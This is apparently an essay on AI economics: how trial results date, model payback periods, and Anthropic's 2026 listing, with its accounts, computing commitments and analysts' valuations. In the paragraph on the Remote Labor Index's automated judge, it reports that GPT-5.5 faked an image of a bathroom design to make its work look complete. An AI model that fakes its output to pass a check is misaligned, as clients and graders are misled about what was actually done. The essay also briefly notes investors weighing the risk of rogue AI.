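Even a quick test can go out of date within weeks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published on 26 October, reports how well AI models did tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements. Fourteen days after publication, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at a lower price (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

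If a trial finds that a tool pays for itself, the next version will probably pay for itself too, unless the seller raises the price or makes the tool worse at that job. A finding that a tool isn't worth buying can go out of date sooner, because the next version could be worth buying. METR's 2025 finding of a slowdown was a negative result like this, and it is now evidence only about early-2025 tools.

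### What remains useful after a new release

The design is often the longest-lasting part of a trial. Because Epoch AI already had its tasks and its standard for human work, Hong could test Fable 5.2 within weeks. A business could do the same with a few hundred of its own invoices and a record of what a clerk did with each one. The first trial would be expensive to prepare, but later ones would cost much less.

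Grading is harder to reuse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. It then scored newer models too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.25% and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a buyer could use such a judge to choose between two tools but not to decide whether either is good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model.

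Findings about which tasks benefit from AI fall somewhere in between. The first successes on the index were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, and that list has surely grown. The finding that the time a project takes a person doesn't predict whether AI can complete it may last longer. AI did some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music. A manager who gives AI only the short jobs may be choosing badly.

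The cost of fitting AI into a business can also outlast several models. Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* quotes OpenAI's finding that AI did GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. That comparison counts only the model's running time and OpenAI's charges for it. Somebody still has to check the work and redo whatever fails:

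expected time = checking time + chance of failure × time to do the task by hand

A GDPval task takes an expert seven hours on average, and graders needed more than an hour for each comparison. Suppose an expert spends one hour checking AI's work and does the task themselves if AI has failed, and that AI's running time is negligible. If AI succeeds 47.6% of the time, the expected time is 4.7 hours, which makes the expert 1.5 times as fast. At a 74% success rate, it is 2.8 hours, or 2.5 times as fast. If AI never failed but the expert still checked its work, the expert would be only seven times as fast. A buyer who measures checking time once can re-estimate the speedup for each new model from its success rate.

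### Savings, prices and profits

A buyer can learn from a trial the most that a tool is worth paying for, but the price also depends heavily on competition. Suppose a tool saves a business $1,000 a month and costs $50 a month to supply. A seller with no rivals could charge nearly $1,000, but if several companies sell equally good tools, the price could fall close to $50. A trial would measure the same saving in both cases, though the seller's gross profit could range from almost nothing to nearly $950 a month.

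The Remote Labor Index's "dollars earned" measure values each completed project at what the human professional charged. An agent that completed all 240 projects would score $143,991. If AI companies competed to do the same work for $50 a project, they would collect $12,000 in total, and clients would keep the rest. An investor who treated $143,991 as potential revenue would then have an estimate about twelve times too high.

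Trials of a single tool also can't show how long its seller will keep its customers, because they don't show how close its rivals are. In the autumn standings of the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 51 projects and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 50. A client with similar work could have used either, which limits what both companies could charge.

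## What company accounts show about how long AI products earn

Close rivals also limit how long a product keeps earning. In an invented example, a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $400 million of gross profit in its first month. As customers move to rivals, its monthly gross profit falls by 10% each month. Its total gross profit is about $2.9 billion after 12 months, covers the development cost after just over 13, and reaches about $3.4 billion after 18.

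Even if the model sells forever, it can never earn more than $4 billion. A product whose gross profit starts at *P* a month and shrinks by a fraction *d* each month earns at most *P*/*d*. The payback time therefore depends heavily on *d*:

| Monthly fall in profit | Most the model can ever earn | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.0bn | 9 months |
| 10% | $4.0bn | 13 months |
| 12% | $3.3bn | 18 months |
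| 15% | $2.7bn | Never |

A company that expected 10% and got 15% would never recover its money. Outsiders can't look this rate up, because AI companies generally publish revenue for the whole business rather than for each model.

### GPT-5's four months

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from Epoch AI, is the best published attempt at such a calculation for a real model. It covers the four months to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. OpenAI's revenue was about $6 billion and the computing power to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. At that rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recoup this spending. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and OpenAI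 replaced GPT-5 after four.

The $5 billion is a rough stand-in for what GPT-5 cost. It leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 relied on and includes work that probably helped later models. Sevilla and colleagues concede there is no clear way to divide research spending between models.

The result depends just as much on how free users are counted. They took up between 40% and 50% of the computing power OpenAI used to serve people in 2025. If the cost of serving them counts as marketing, the gross profit for the four months is closer to $4 billion and the payback time falls to about five months, so GPT-5 comes close to paying for itself. But OpenAI still had to pay for the free users, and once Sevilla and colleagues included staff, marketing and office costs, the business roughly broke even before any research spending. OpenAI also owed Microsoft roughly 20% of its revenue.

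A model can go on earning after its maker releases a better one. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that OpenAI's overall margin rose because customers moved towards older, cheaper models and enterprise deals, while the newest models did not become more profitable to run. Epoch's estimate of a 30% gross margin covers everything OpenAI sold in those months, including older models, although FutureSearch treats it as a figure for the newest models. The estimate therefore can't be used to work out how much GPT-5 earned by itself, or how much it went on earning after December.

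Altman and Amodei have suggested that each model earns back its own cost and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. This could be true. For example, if a model costs $1 billion in one year and earns $2 billion of gross profit in the next, when the company spends $4 billion on a successor, the company reports a $2 billion loss even though the model earned twice what it cost. If the successor then earns $8 billion and development costs stay at $4 billion, the company makes a $4 billion profit. But a company that stops increasing its development spending may lose its customers to competitors that keep increasing theirs.

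### Anthropic's first public accounts

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing allow a test of the whole company. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The quarterly figures come from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and from his later article, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026):

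| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4,731m | 132% | −$1,667m |
| Second quarter | $11,555m | 144% | +$974m |
| Third quarter | $16,956m | 47% | −$567m |

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. In the latter quarter, revenue covered all of the company's costs, including running existing models and developing new ones. Covering all costs is a tougher test than the one GPT-5 failed, but one profitable quarter doesn't establish that any particular model paid for itself.

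Reports of Anthropic's first-half loss range from under $1 billion to more than $80 billion, depending on which items they count. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar instruments, mainly because Anthropic itself had become more valuable. Damodaran subtracted that amount and described the remaining $8 billion or so as an operating loss. But Anthropic had also recorded $8.7 billion of other non-cash charges on financial instruments, so the figure to use for the business itself is $693 million.

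Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin, which excludes both these charges and share-based pay, still fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

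A payback estimate for Claude would have to separate the cost of computing power used to serve customers from the cost of computing power used for research. The press reports don't give a usable split because their figures conflict. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts customer computing at $2.4 billion and research computing at $9.7 billion for the first half, but Franzen's total for all computing and infrastructure is only $8.95 billion.

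Anthropic's income also depends on a few very large customers. Damodaran reports that the top five supply 25% of revenue. Losing an average-sized customer from this group before the second quarter would have reduced that quarter's revenue by nearly $580 million, compared with an operating profit of $974 million. About 250 customers spent at least $10 million each in the year to September, and more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million.

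### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts in a stock market filing. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of those costs went to one supplier, Microsoft, and exceeded OpenAI's total revenue.

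OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. Anthropic spent $2.84 per dollar in the first half of 2025 and $1.04 in the first half of 2026. The two companies' ratios were similar in 2025, so the gap between OpenAI's 2025 figure and Anthropic's 2026 figure may be due more to the different dates than to differences between the companies.

Spending on future models probably doesn't explain OpenAI's whole loss. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the company spent $15 billion on research and development for the year. Without that spending, OpenAI would still have lost about $6 billion, though the estimate may leave out some research costs that the audited accounts include.

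### Commitments that run to 2045

Anthropic's first filing, on 26 October 2026, gave no total for its computing commitments, so reporters added up different sets of contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, got $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Anthropic then gave a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. The last figure is the one to use. It covers purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing.

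EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments estimated in the 2 November amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

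Anthropic's customers have committed to paying it much less than it has committed to paying its cloud providers. Usage fees supplied about 80% of first-half revenue, and many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, signed contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity.

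A comparison with GPT-5's four months overstates the mismatch, because Anthropic can run each new Claude model on the same chips. No single model has to earn back the cost of a contract that lasts for years, but Anthropic does need an unbroken series of models that customers will pay for.

The payments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year. If computing costs stay at 48% of revenue, Anthropic needs average revenue of about $220 billion a year, over three times its third-quarter pace. It would reach that level in about nine months if revenue grew 47% a quarter, or in about three years at 10% a quarter. An investor's view of the commitments therefore depends mostly on how quickly growth slows.

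Anthropic has some protection if growth is slower than expected. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Anthropic (2026) then announced that 1.127 billion shares were sold in its listing at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, since the company's first filing allowed for them to sell shares too. If Anthropic received all of it and its revenue covered only its other costs, it could keep making its computing payments for a little over two years.

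Some contracts are also easier to leave. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can withdraw with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Three months' payments come to $3.75 billion, about 8% of the contract's $45 billion maximum. However, SpaceX can also use the clause to withdraw the capacity. Later deals raised the most Anthropic might pay SpaceX to $120.5 billion, so it matters a lot whether they contain a similar clause.

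### When demand comes a year late

Amodei's warning about bankruptcy also applies if the expected growth is only a year late, and the delay does far more damage when a company has planned for faster growth. Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue expects tenfold growth and orders computing power worth half of next year's expected revenue. If the growth comes a year late, the company has $10 billion of revenue and a $50 billion bill. If it had expected revenue only to double, it would have ordered $10 billion of computing power, which it could just pay for, with nothing left for salaries.

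Anthropic has had to plan around growth close to this. Its run rate had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion when it announced its largest computing commitment yet, with Google and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). By the third quarter, revenue growth had slowed to about a third of its second-quarter rate.

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei also described the opposite danger, that a company which buys too little computing power may lose customers to competitors. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts. If the forecasts are right, demand will fall below that level in one year out of ten. If each year's error is independent, the chance of at least one such year in five is 41%. A shortfall needn't bankrupt a company, especially one with plenty of cash. But locating the tenth percentile requires an estimate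 of the odds of a jump in AI progress, which may be impossible to make.

In 2026 Anthropic seems to have erred on the safer side. It had too little long-term computing capacity and spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term capacity, which it said cost significantly more. Planning for low demand reduced the risk of bankruptcy but helped turn a quarterly profit into a loss. Committing to more capacity also carries risk, as Anthropic warns that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements too.

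### How long AI chips stay useful

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation. If it expects $60 billion of chips to last six years, the yearly cost is $10 billion. If it expects them to last three years, the yearly cost is $20 billion. If the chips bring in $15 billion a year before depreciation, the company reports a yearly profit of $5 billion using the six-year estimate and a loss of $5 billion using the three-year estimate, even though the cash coming in is the same.

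In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by assuming that AI chips last too long. He argued that new generations of chips arrive every two or three years, while the companies spread the cost over as many as six. Nvidia replied that customers still made heavy use of chips it had introduced in 2020. That year Amazon had shortened its estimate of how long some servers last from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta had lengthened its own estimate to five and a half.

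Burry is right that an old chip can compare poorly with a new one, but it is still worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. The high price of short-term computing power in 2026 supports Nvidia's side, because buyers don't pay a premium when good chips stand idle. But that price comes from a shortage. If companies finish their planned data centres just as demand slows, the least efficient chips could lose most of their value within a few months.

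A company that rents its equipment still bears the risk that it becomes outdated before the lease ends. One of Anthropic's leases requires $125.2 billion of rent over five years. If the rent were equal each year and the equipment were competitive for only three years, Anthropic would still owe about $50 billion for the last two, when it would be using old chips against rivals with new ones.

### What chipmakers can plan for

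Chipmakers have accounted for fast obsolescence for decades. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held well enough for manufacturers, their suppliers and their customers to plan around it. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, typically spreads the cost of its machines over about five years, although its buildings last much longer.

Suppose a chip factory costs $12 billion and earns $5 billion in its first year, and its profit then falls by 30% a year as newer factories open. It earns $13.9 billion over five years, so before discounting it is worth building. If profit falls by 50% a year, it earns only $9.7 billion. An owner can build with some confidence if past declines have long been close to 30%, but if they have been both 30% and 50%, with no way to predict which comes next, the owner can't tell whether the factory will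 recover its cost.

Profits can be unstable even when a technology improves predictably. Micron, which makes memory chips, lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year when demand and prices fell, even though chips were improving about as expected.

A chipmaker has to publish its assumptions about how long its machines will last, and investors can compare them with how long the machines actually lasted. AI companies and their investors have less information. US accounting rules generally require a company to record research spending as a cost immediately, so an AI model usually has no estimated life in its maker's accounts. Anthropic's investors, for example, can check its revenue and costs, but they have to estimate the life of Claude Fable 5.2 themselves.

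### How a product stops earning

A product can lose its income because of its maker's next model, a rival, a price cut or a government order. These affect the company very differently.

A company loses least when its own next model replaces the old one, because customers may simply move to the new model. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, which means that customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total. They had stayed through several generations of Claude. But retention can be this high even if many customers leave. If ten customers each spend $1 million, then five leave and the others raise their spending to $18 million each, retention is still 900%. Damodaran also points out that nobody has fully tested Anthropic's argument that customers won't abandon Claude once they depend on it, because those customers haven't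 yet been through a downturn.

Rivals seem to have taken some business from Anthropic in the third quarter. Damodaran attributes its slower growth to OpenAI's rising market share, limited computing capacity and companies moving to cheaper open-source models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on quality, saying that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The cause matters for a valuation because new data centres would let Anthropic meet demand it had lacked the capacity to serve, but if quality was the problem, it could lose customers whenever a rival has the better model for a few months.

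The accounts contain some evidence for both. Anthropic probably would not have bought so much expensive short-term capacity if it had no use for it. But price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. Cuts of that size every quarter would lower the average price by about 13% a year, which is modest for a technology that improves this fast.

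Published prices can be a misleading guide to what AI costs to supply. A commenter on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* notes that DeepSeek's price of $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model included a temporary 75% discount from the regular price of $3.48.

How much a price cut hurts a seller depends on its costs. Suppose a company sells something for $10 that costs $7 to supply, a gross margin of 30%, which is about what Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI. A 10% price cut removes a third of the company's gross profit on each sale, so it has to sell 50% more to earn the same total. If the cost also falls by $1, the profit on each sale stays the same and any extra sales add to the total. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that costs will keep falling but argues that customers' total spending has to rise if AI companies are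 to become profitable. Anthropic has so far had both falling costs and rising customer spending, but its accounts don't yet cover a period in which usage stopped growing.

A government order can suddenly stop a product's income. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July. Even a short interruption is expensive when a product earns most of its money early. If the hypothetical $3 billion model lost 19 days of its first month, it would miss about $250 million of gross profit. Because its profits keep shrinking, making up that loss would extend the payback time from 13 months to 16.

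The effect of the withdrawal is hard to see in Anthropic's results. The withdrawal happened in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled and the company made its operating profit. Customers could still use other Claude models, which probably kept much of the revenue with Anthropic, whereas a start-up with only one model would have had nothing left to sell.

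## How analysts valued Anthropic at its 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026. Trading began on 19 November, so investors had 24 days to value the company from seven quarters of revenue figures. Analysts' published valuations of the whole company ranged from under $1 billion to $2 trillion.

### Damodaran's forecast to 2036

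Damodaran published his valuation two days after the filing. According to 金融界, he compared the job to reading a gifted kindergartener's report card and deciding how much to put into the child's college fund. These are his main inputs:

| Input | Figure |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2036 | about $1 trillion |
| Operating margin | 27.5% |
| Extra revenue for each dollar of new capital | $3 |
| Cost of capital, which serves as the discount rate | 9.74% |
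| Resulting value | $1.48 trillion |

The revenue figure depends on how big the market for AI products becomes and how much of it Anthropic wins. *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) puts the whole market at about $250 billion a year now. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, about a third of the market. If Anthropic keeps that share, the market has to grow to about $3.1 trillion for the company to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue. If its fourth quarter matches the October run rate, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion. Revenue would then have to grow by an average of 34% a year to reach $1 trillion in ten years.

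At a 27.5% margin, revenue of $1 trillion leaves $275 billion of operating profit. Anthropic's best quarter so far had a margin of about 8%.

At $3 of revenue per dollar of capital, Anthropic would also need to invest about $316 billion to add $947 billion of revenue. That figure can be far below its commitments of $900.9 billion because Anthropic rents most of its computing power, and rent counts as a running cost, which lowers the margin, rather than as investment. As Damodaran notes, the accounts so far show little investment in computing. The 27.5% margin therefore has to hold after Anthropic has paid for nearly all its chips and data centres, which makes it a bolder assumption than it would be for an ordinary software company.

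The last step is the terminal value. With an illustrative tax rate of 25% and growth of 3% a year after 2036, Anthropic would have about $202 billion of cash left in 2037 after tax and new investment. Dividing that by 6.74% (9.74% minus the 3% growth rate) gives $3.0 trillion at the end of 2036, which is worth $1.19 trillion today. Roughly 80% of the $1.48 trillion valuation therefore comes from the years after 2036, and the rest comes from cash earned before then and money Anthropic already has.

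金融界 also reports a worst case of $200 billion and a best case of $1.5 trillion for 2036 revenue. The table keeps every other input the same, and its last column assumes that the total changes in proportion to revenue.

| Revenue in 2036 | Operating profit | Value today of cash after 2036 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $55bn | $0.24tn | $0.3tn |
| $1,000bn | $275bn | $1.19tn | $1.48tn |
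| $1,500bn | $413bn | $1.78tn | $2.2tn |

The worst case is probably too generous, because a company that missed its revenue forecast by 80% would be unlikely to keep a 27.5% margin. A 15% margin would reduce the value of the cash after 2036 from $0.24 trillion to $0.12 trillion. The research firm New Constructs had a similarly low estimate of $144 billion, and calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*).

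The discount rate also affects the valuation, though less than revenue does. On the investment platform Webull, Chan Ahn calculates how much revenue would justify a $2 trillion valuation. Anthropic would need about $725 billion in revenue in 2036 at a 10% discount rate, and about $950 billion at 13%.

### Pricing by 2028 revenue

A week before the filing, Damodaran predicted that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI rather than value them. In his terms, investors value a company by estimating its future cash flows and their risk, and price it by looking at what others pay for similar companies and adjusting for size, using a measure such as run rate.

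*The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), by PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investments, compares Anthropic's price with OpenAI's. PitchBook scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for quality and OpenAI 4.8. At their private valuations of $965 billion and $852 billion, investors were paying $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion per point for OpenAI, and PitchBook concluded that one of the two prices was wrong. A comparison like this might show which share is cheaper, but both could still cost several times what they are worth.

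To value Anthropic for the listing, bankers forecast its 2028 revenue and multiplied it by a number taken from companies that are already publicly traded, a shortcut described in Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. They reportedly arrived at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, or between 7.5 and 10.5 times the forecast. They had an obvious reason to look two years ahead, since a value of $1.4 trillion is about 26 times Anthropic's likely revenue for 2026, which sounds absurd, but only about 7 times its forecast revenue for 2028.

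The forecast itself isn't wild. Revenue has to grow by about 15% a quarter from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2028, and it had just grown by 47% in one quarter. But small errors in the quarterly rate compound quickly:

| Growth per quarter | Revenue in 2028 | Value at 7.2 times revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $139bn | $1.0tn |
| 15% | $196bn | $1.4tn |
| 20% | $272bn | $2.0tn |

Cape Fear Advisors found that even next year's revenue is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic is worth $2 trillion. It assumed that an investor buys at that valuation and that Anthropic's revenue then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the investor earns between 2.2% and 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, the investor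 earns between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. Over ten years, $100 would grow to about $124 at the lowest of these returns and about $367 at the highest.

A revenue multiple also leaves out costs. The economist Baker (2026), in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, mocks a Financial Times calculator that uses only a revenue target and a multiple. If Anthropic had revenue and costs of $300 billion each, a multiple of five would still value it at $1.5 trillion. This objection doesn't depend on Baker's estimate of Anthropic's computing costs, which seems too high. He puts them at several hundred billion dollars a year, but the company's known commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year.

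The calculator in *Is Anthropic worth $2 trillion?* (Etzioni, 2026) partly meets the objection because it also takes a profit margin as an input. If Anthropic has revenue of $195 billion in 2028 and is valued at 30 times profit, it is worth about $1.5 trillion with a 25% margin and $585 billion with a 10% margin.

On 7 December, at a Fortune conference in San Francisco, three investment professionals discussed why AI companies are so hard to price. *Wall Street still can't price AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Nizar Tarhuni, PitchBook's head of research, said it was difficult to ask investors to "bank 80%" of a company's present value in its terminal value. AI companies may still be using up cash in years four to six, so buyers have to trust forecasts for years 12 to 14 in a fast-changing industry. Tarhuni thought investors made an exception for Anthropic because it was growing as fast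 as a young start-up despite its enormous size, which made them more comfortable with forecasts for years two and three.

That explains the appeal of the 2028 multiple, but I don't think it removes the problem. Anthropic will probably have little cash to spare for shareholders before 2029, so someone who pays 7 times 2028 revenue is paying almost entirely for later years. Damodaran's valuation also depends almost entirely on those years, but he had to state a margin and a discount rate, which other people can dispute.

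### Phalippou's objection

Phalippou published his reply to the trillion-dollar valuations on 11 November, the day after Anthropic disclosed that it was aiming for a valuation of as much as $1.4 trillion. He valued the company at under $1 billion and offered no model for that figure. The figure seems more a provocation than an estimate, since Anthropic held over $100 billion in cash, but his argument against the other valuations is more serious.

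He starts by asking what Anthropic would have to earn to justify its $1.4 trillion price. At 25 times yearly earnings, it would need about $56 billion of lasting annual profit, which means $280 billion of revenue at a 20% net margin. He accepts that Anthropic might achieve this or a good deal more, but he can't find evidence that "allows anyone to attach meaningful probabilities to these outcomes today".

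This arithmetic understates what Anthropic must earn because it ignores how long the buyer waits for a return. If the buyer receives nothing until 2036 and wants 9.74% a year, the company has to be worth $3.5 trillion by then. At the same multiple and margin, that requires $142 billion of profit and about $709 billion of revenue. Phalippou's revenue requirement is then not so far below the $1 trillion that Damodaran forecasts. Phalippou and Damodaran differ mainly on whether anyone can say how likely Anthropic is to meet it.

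Phalippou is doubtful partly because the AI industry looks increasingly like an infrastructure programme. Developers need chips, electricity and data centres, and the suppliers can charge a lot for them. Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 American data centre projects in the second quarter of 2026. AI could therefore create enormous value but leave most of it with the suppliers. Damodaran sees a similar conflict of interest, since the rent that AI product companies pay is revenue for the companies that build the data centres.

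Phalippou also doubts that Anthropic has a lasting advantage over its rivals. He cites the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. In March 2026 the top four companies were 22 points apart, with Anthropic first on 1,503 and OpenAI fourth on 1,481. A 22-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. Users can also export what Claude has learned about them and take it to a competitor. Phalippou grants that a business with Claude built into its software and security systems would find it much harder to leave. The leaderboard is also a weak guide to Anthropic's advantage among business customers, because they pay largely for long coding jobs rather than for pleasant answers.

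He jokes that the difference between a $1 trillion valuation and a $1.5 trillion one probably depends on whether the analyst chose perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. In the calculation above, that half percentage point adds only about $91 billion. The forecast for 2036 revenue has a far larger effect. If anything, this supports his case, because an analyst can use economic history to justify a long-run growth rate but has very little evidence for the size of the AI market in ten years.

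A buyer still has to act on some estimate, and a rough one may be enough. Suppose Anthropic is worth either $2.2 trillion or $0.3 trillion, as in the best and worst cases above. Buying at a valuation of $1.4 trillion makes sense if the best case has at least a 57% chance, while buying at $2 trillion requires 89%. An investor without a firm estimate of that chance might still be confident that it is below 89%.

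I find this reply convincing against the highest prices but not against those near the middle. If the true chance of the best case is 40% rather than 57%, the company is worth about $1.1 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion, and nobody has evidence that could show which chance is right. Phalippou does defend valuation in private equity, where a buyer sets a business plan, a holding period and a target return, works out the highest price that fits them, and can later check the results against the plan. A shareholder could do something similar by writing down the revenue Anthropic must reach in 2028 and selling if it falls short.

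### The first week of trading

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, then set the price at $83. Trading opened on 19 November at about $111, 34% above that price. Within a week the shares had fallen at least 25% from the opening price, to below $83.

If the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic was aiming for corresponds to $78 a share, the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, almost exactly Damodaran's figure, and the opening price valued it at about $2 trillion. With his other inputs unchanged, the opening price implied revenue of about $1.35 trillion in 2036, and the price a few days later implied $1 trillion or less. It's hard to think of any AI news in those days that could justify cutting a 2036 revenue forecast by $350 billion.

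The episode is decent evidence that investors had no firm basis for the price. The offering would have raised about $32 billion more at the opening price, so the bankers seemed at first to have priced the shares far too low, but by the end of the week the price seemed slightly too high. Lichtenberg reports that Ashley MacNeill of Vista Equity Partners, who spent 12 years taking technology companies public at Morgan Stanley, complained on the December panel that a company hoping to cure cancer "can't figure out how to price its IPO".

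However, shares in ordinary companies also rise and fall sharply after a listing, and Anthropic sold only about 6% of its shares, so a small group of eager or nervous buyers could move the price of the whole company. The market was already volatile. Two weeks earlier, according to Damodaran, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares had fallen by close to 6% in a day. A week of trading also can't test a forecast for 2036, so the shares' fall from $83 doesn't prove Damodaran wrong.

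Revenue and margins will provide a better test. In an interview reported in 东方财富网's *AI龙头明年迎来“现实检验”，OpenAI万亿上市难度很大！* (2026), Damodaran said he expected a "reality check" for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2027, as investors examine their finances more closely.

The panel disagreed about what investors should look at. Jill Chase of CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, said that AI companies can no longer offer highly predictable revenue and that public markets need to change how they assess these companies. MacNeill considered predictability the most important condition for a successful listing, and expected companies to start publishing new measures specific to AI. Better measures might help investors forecast the next two years, but would not do much for forecasts of years 12 to 14.

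### Smooth growth and self-improving AI

In its amended prospectus of 10 November, nine days before trading began, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. This gave investors a reason to doubt any forecast that assumed steady progress. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen current models do.

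This is hard to reconcile with a forecast in which revenue grows by an average of 34% a year until 2036 and by 3% a year after that. If AI is about to accelerate its own development, there is no particular reason for fast growth to last exactly ten years and then give way to slow, steady growth.

The acceleration could raise or lower Anthropic's value. If it brought everything in Damodaran's forecast forward by five years, so that Anthropic earned $1 trillion of revenue in 2031, the company would be worth about $2.4 trillion today instead of $1.48 trillion. If it instead left the forecast unchanged but added a 5% chance each year of a break that left shareholders with nothing, the cash after 2036 would be worth about $0.4 trillion instead of $1.19 trillion. Buyers had little to help them judge which case was more likely, because Anthropic had redacted so much of METR's evidence about the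 acceleration.

Some investors also considered the danger that AI systems might escape human control. In Dina's account of the case against the listing, PitchBook and Bloomberg weigh the risk of rogue AI along with the outlook for growth. A smaller accident matters more for Anthropic's share price than a catastrophe that ended the economy, because the catastrophe would hit all shares alike. The smaller accident could lead to lawsuits, new laws or a ban on Anthropic's best models while the rest of the stock market carried on. 金融界 lists changes in regulation among the risks Damodaran identified.

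Shareholders would also have almost no say in how Anthropic responded. The founders control 50.1% of the votes, and as a public benefit corporation the company may legally weigh its mission against profit. Damodaran complained that this combination lets Anthropic do nearly anything with investors' money. For example, a buyer who had forecast revenue from the trend in model releases had no vote on the delay to Anthropic's next model.

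## What bond and share prices say about expected AI progress

Anthropic's first week of trading made one company's share price look like an unreliable guide to what investors expect from AI. Government bonds are a better guide because a US government bond pays the same amount whichever AI company wins. Its price depends mainly on how much people want money later instead of now, which should change if they expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone.

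### Why explosive growth would raise interest rates

In a forum post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned this idea into an argument about when transformative AI will arrive. They used a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

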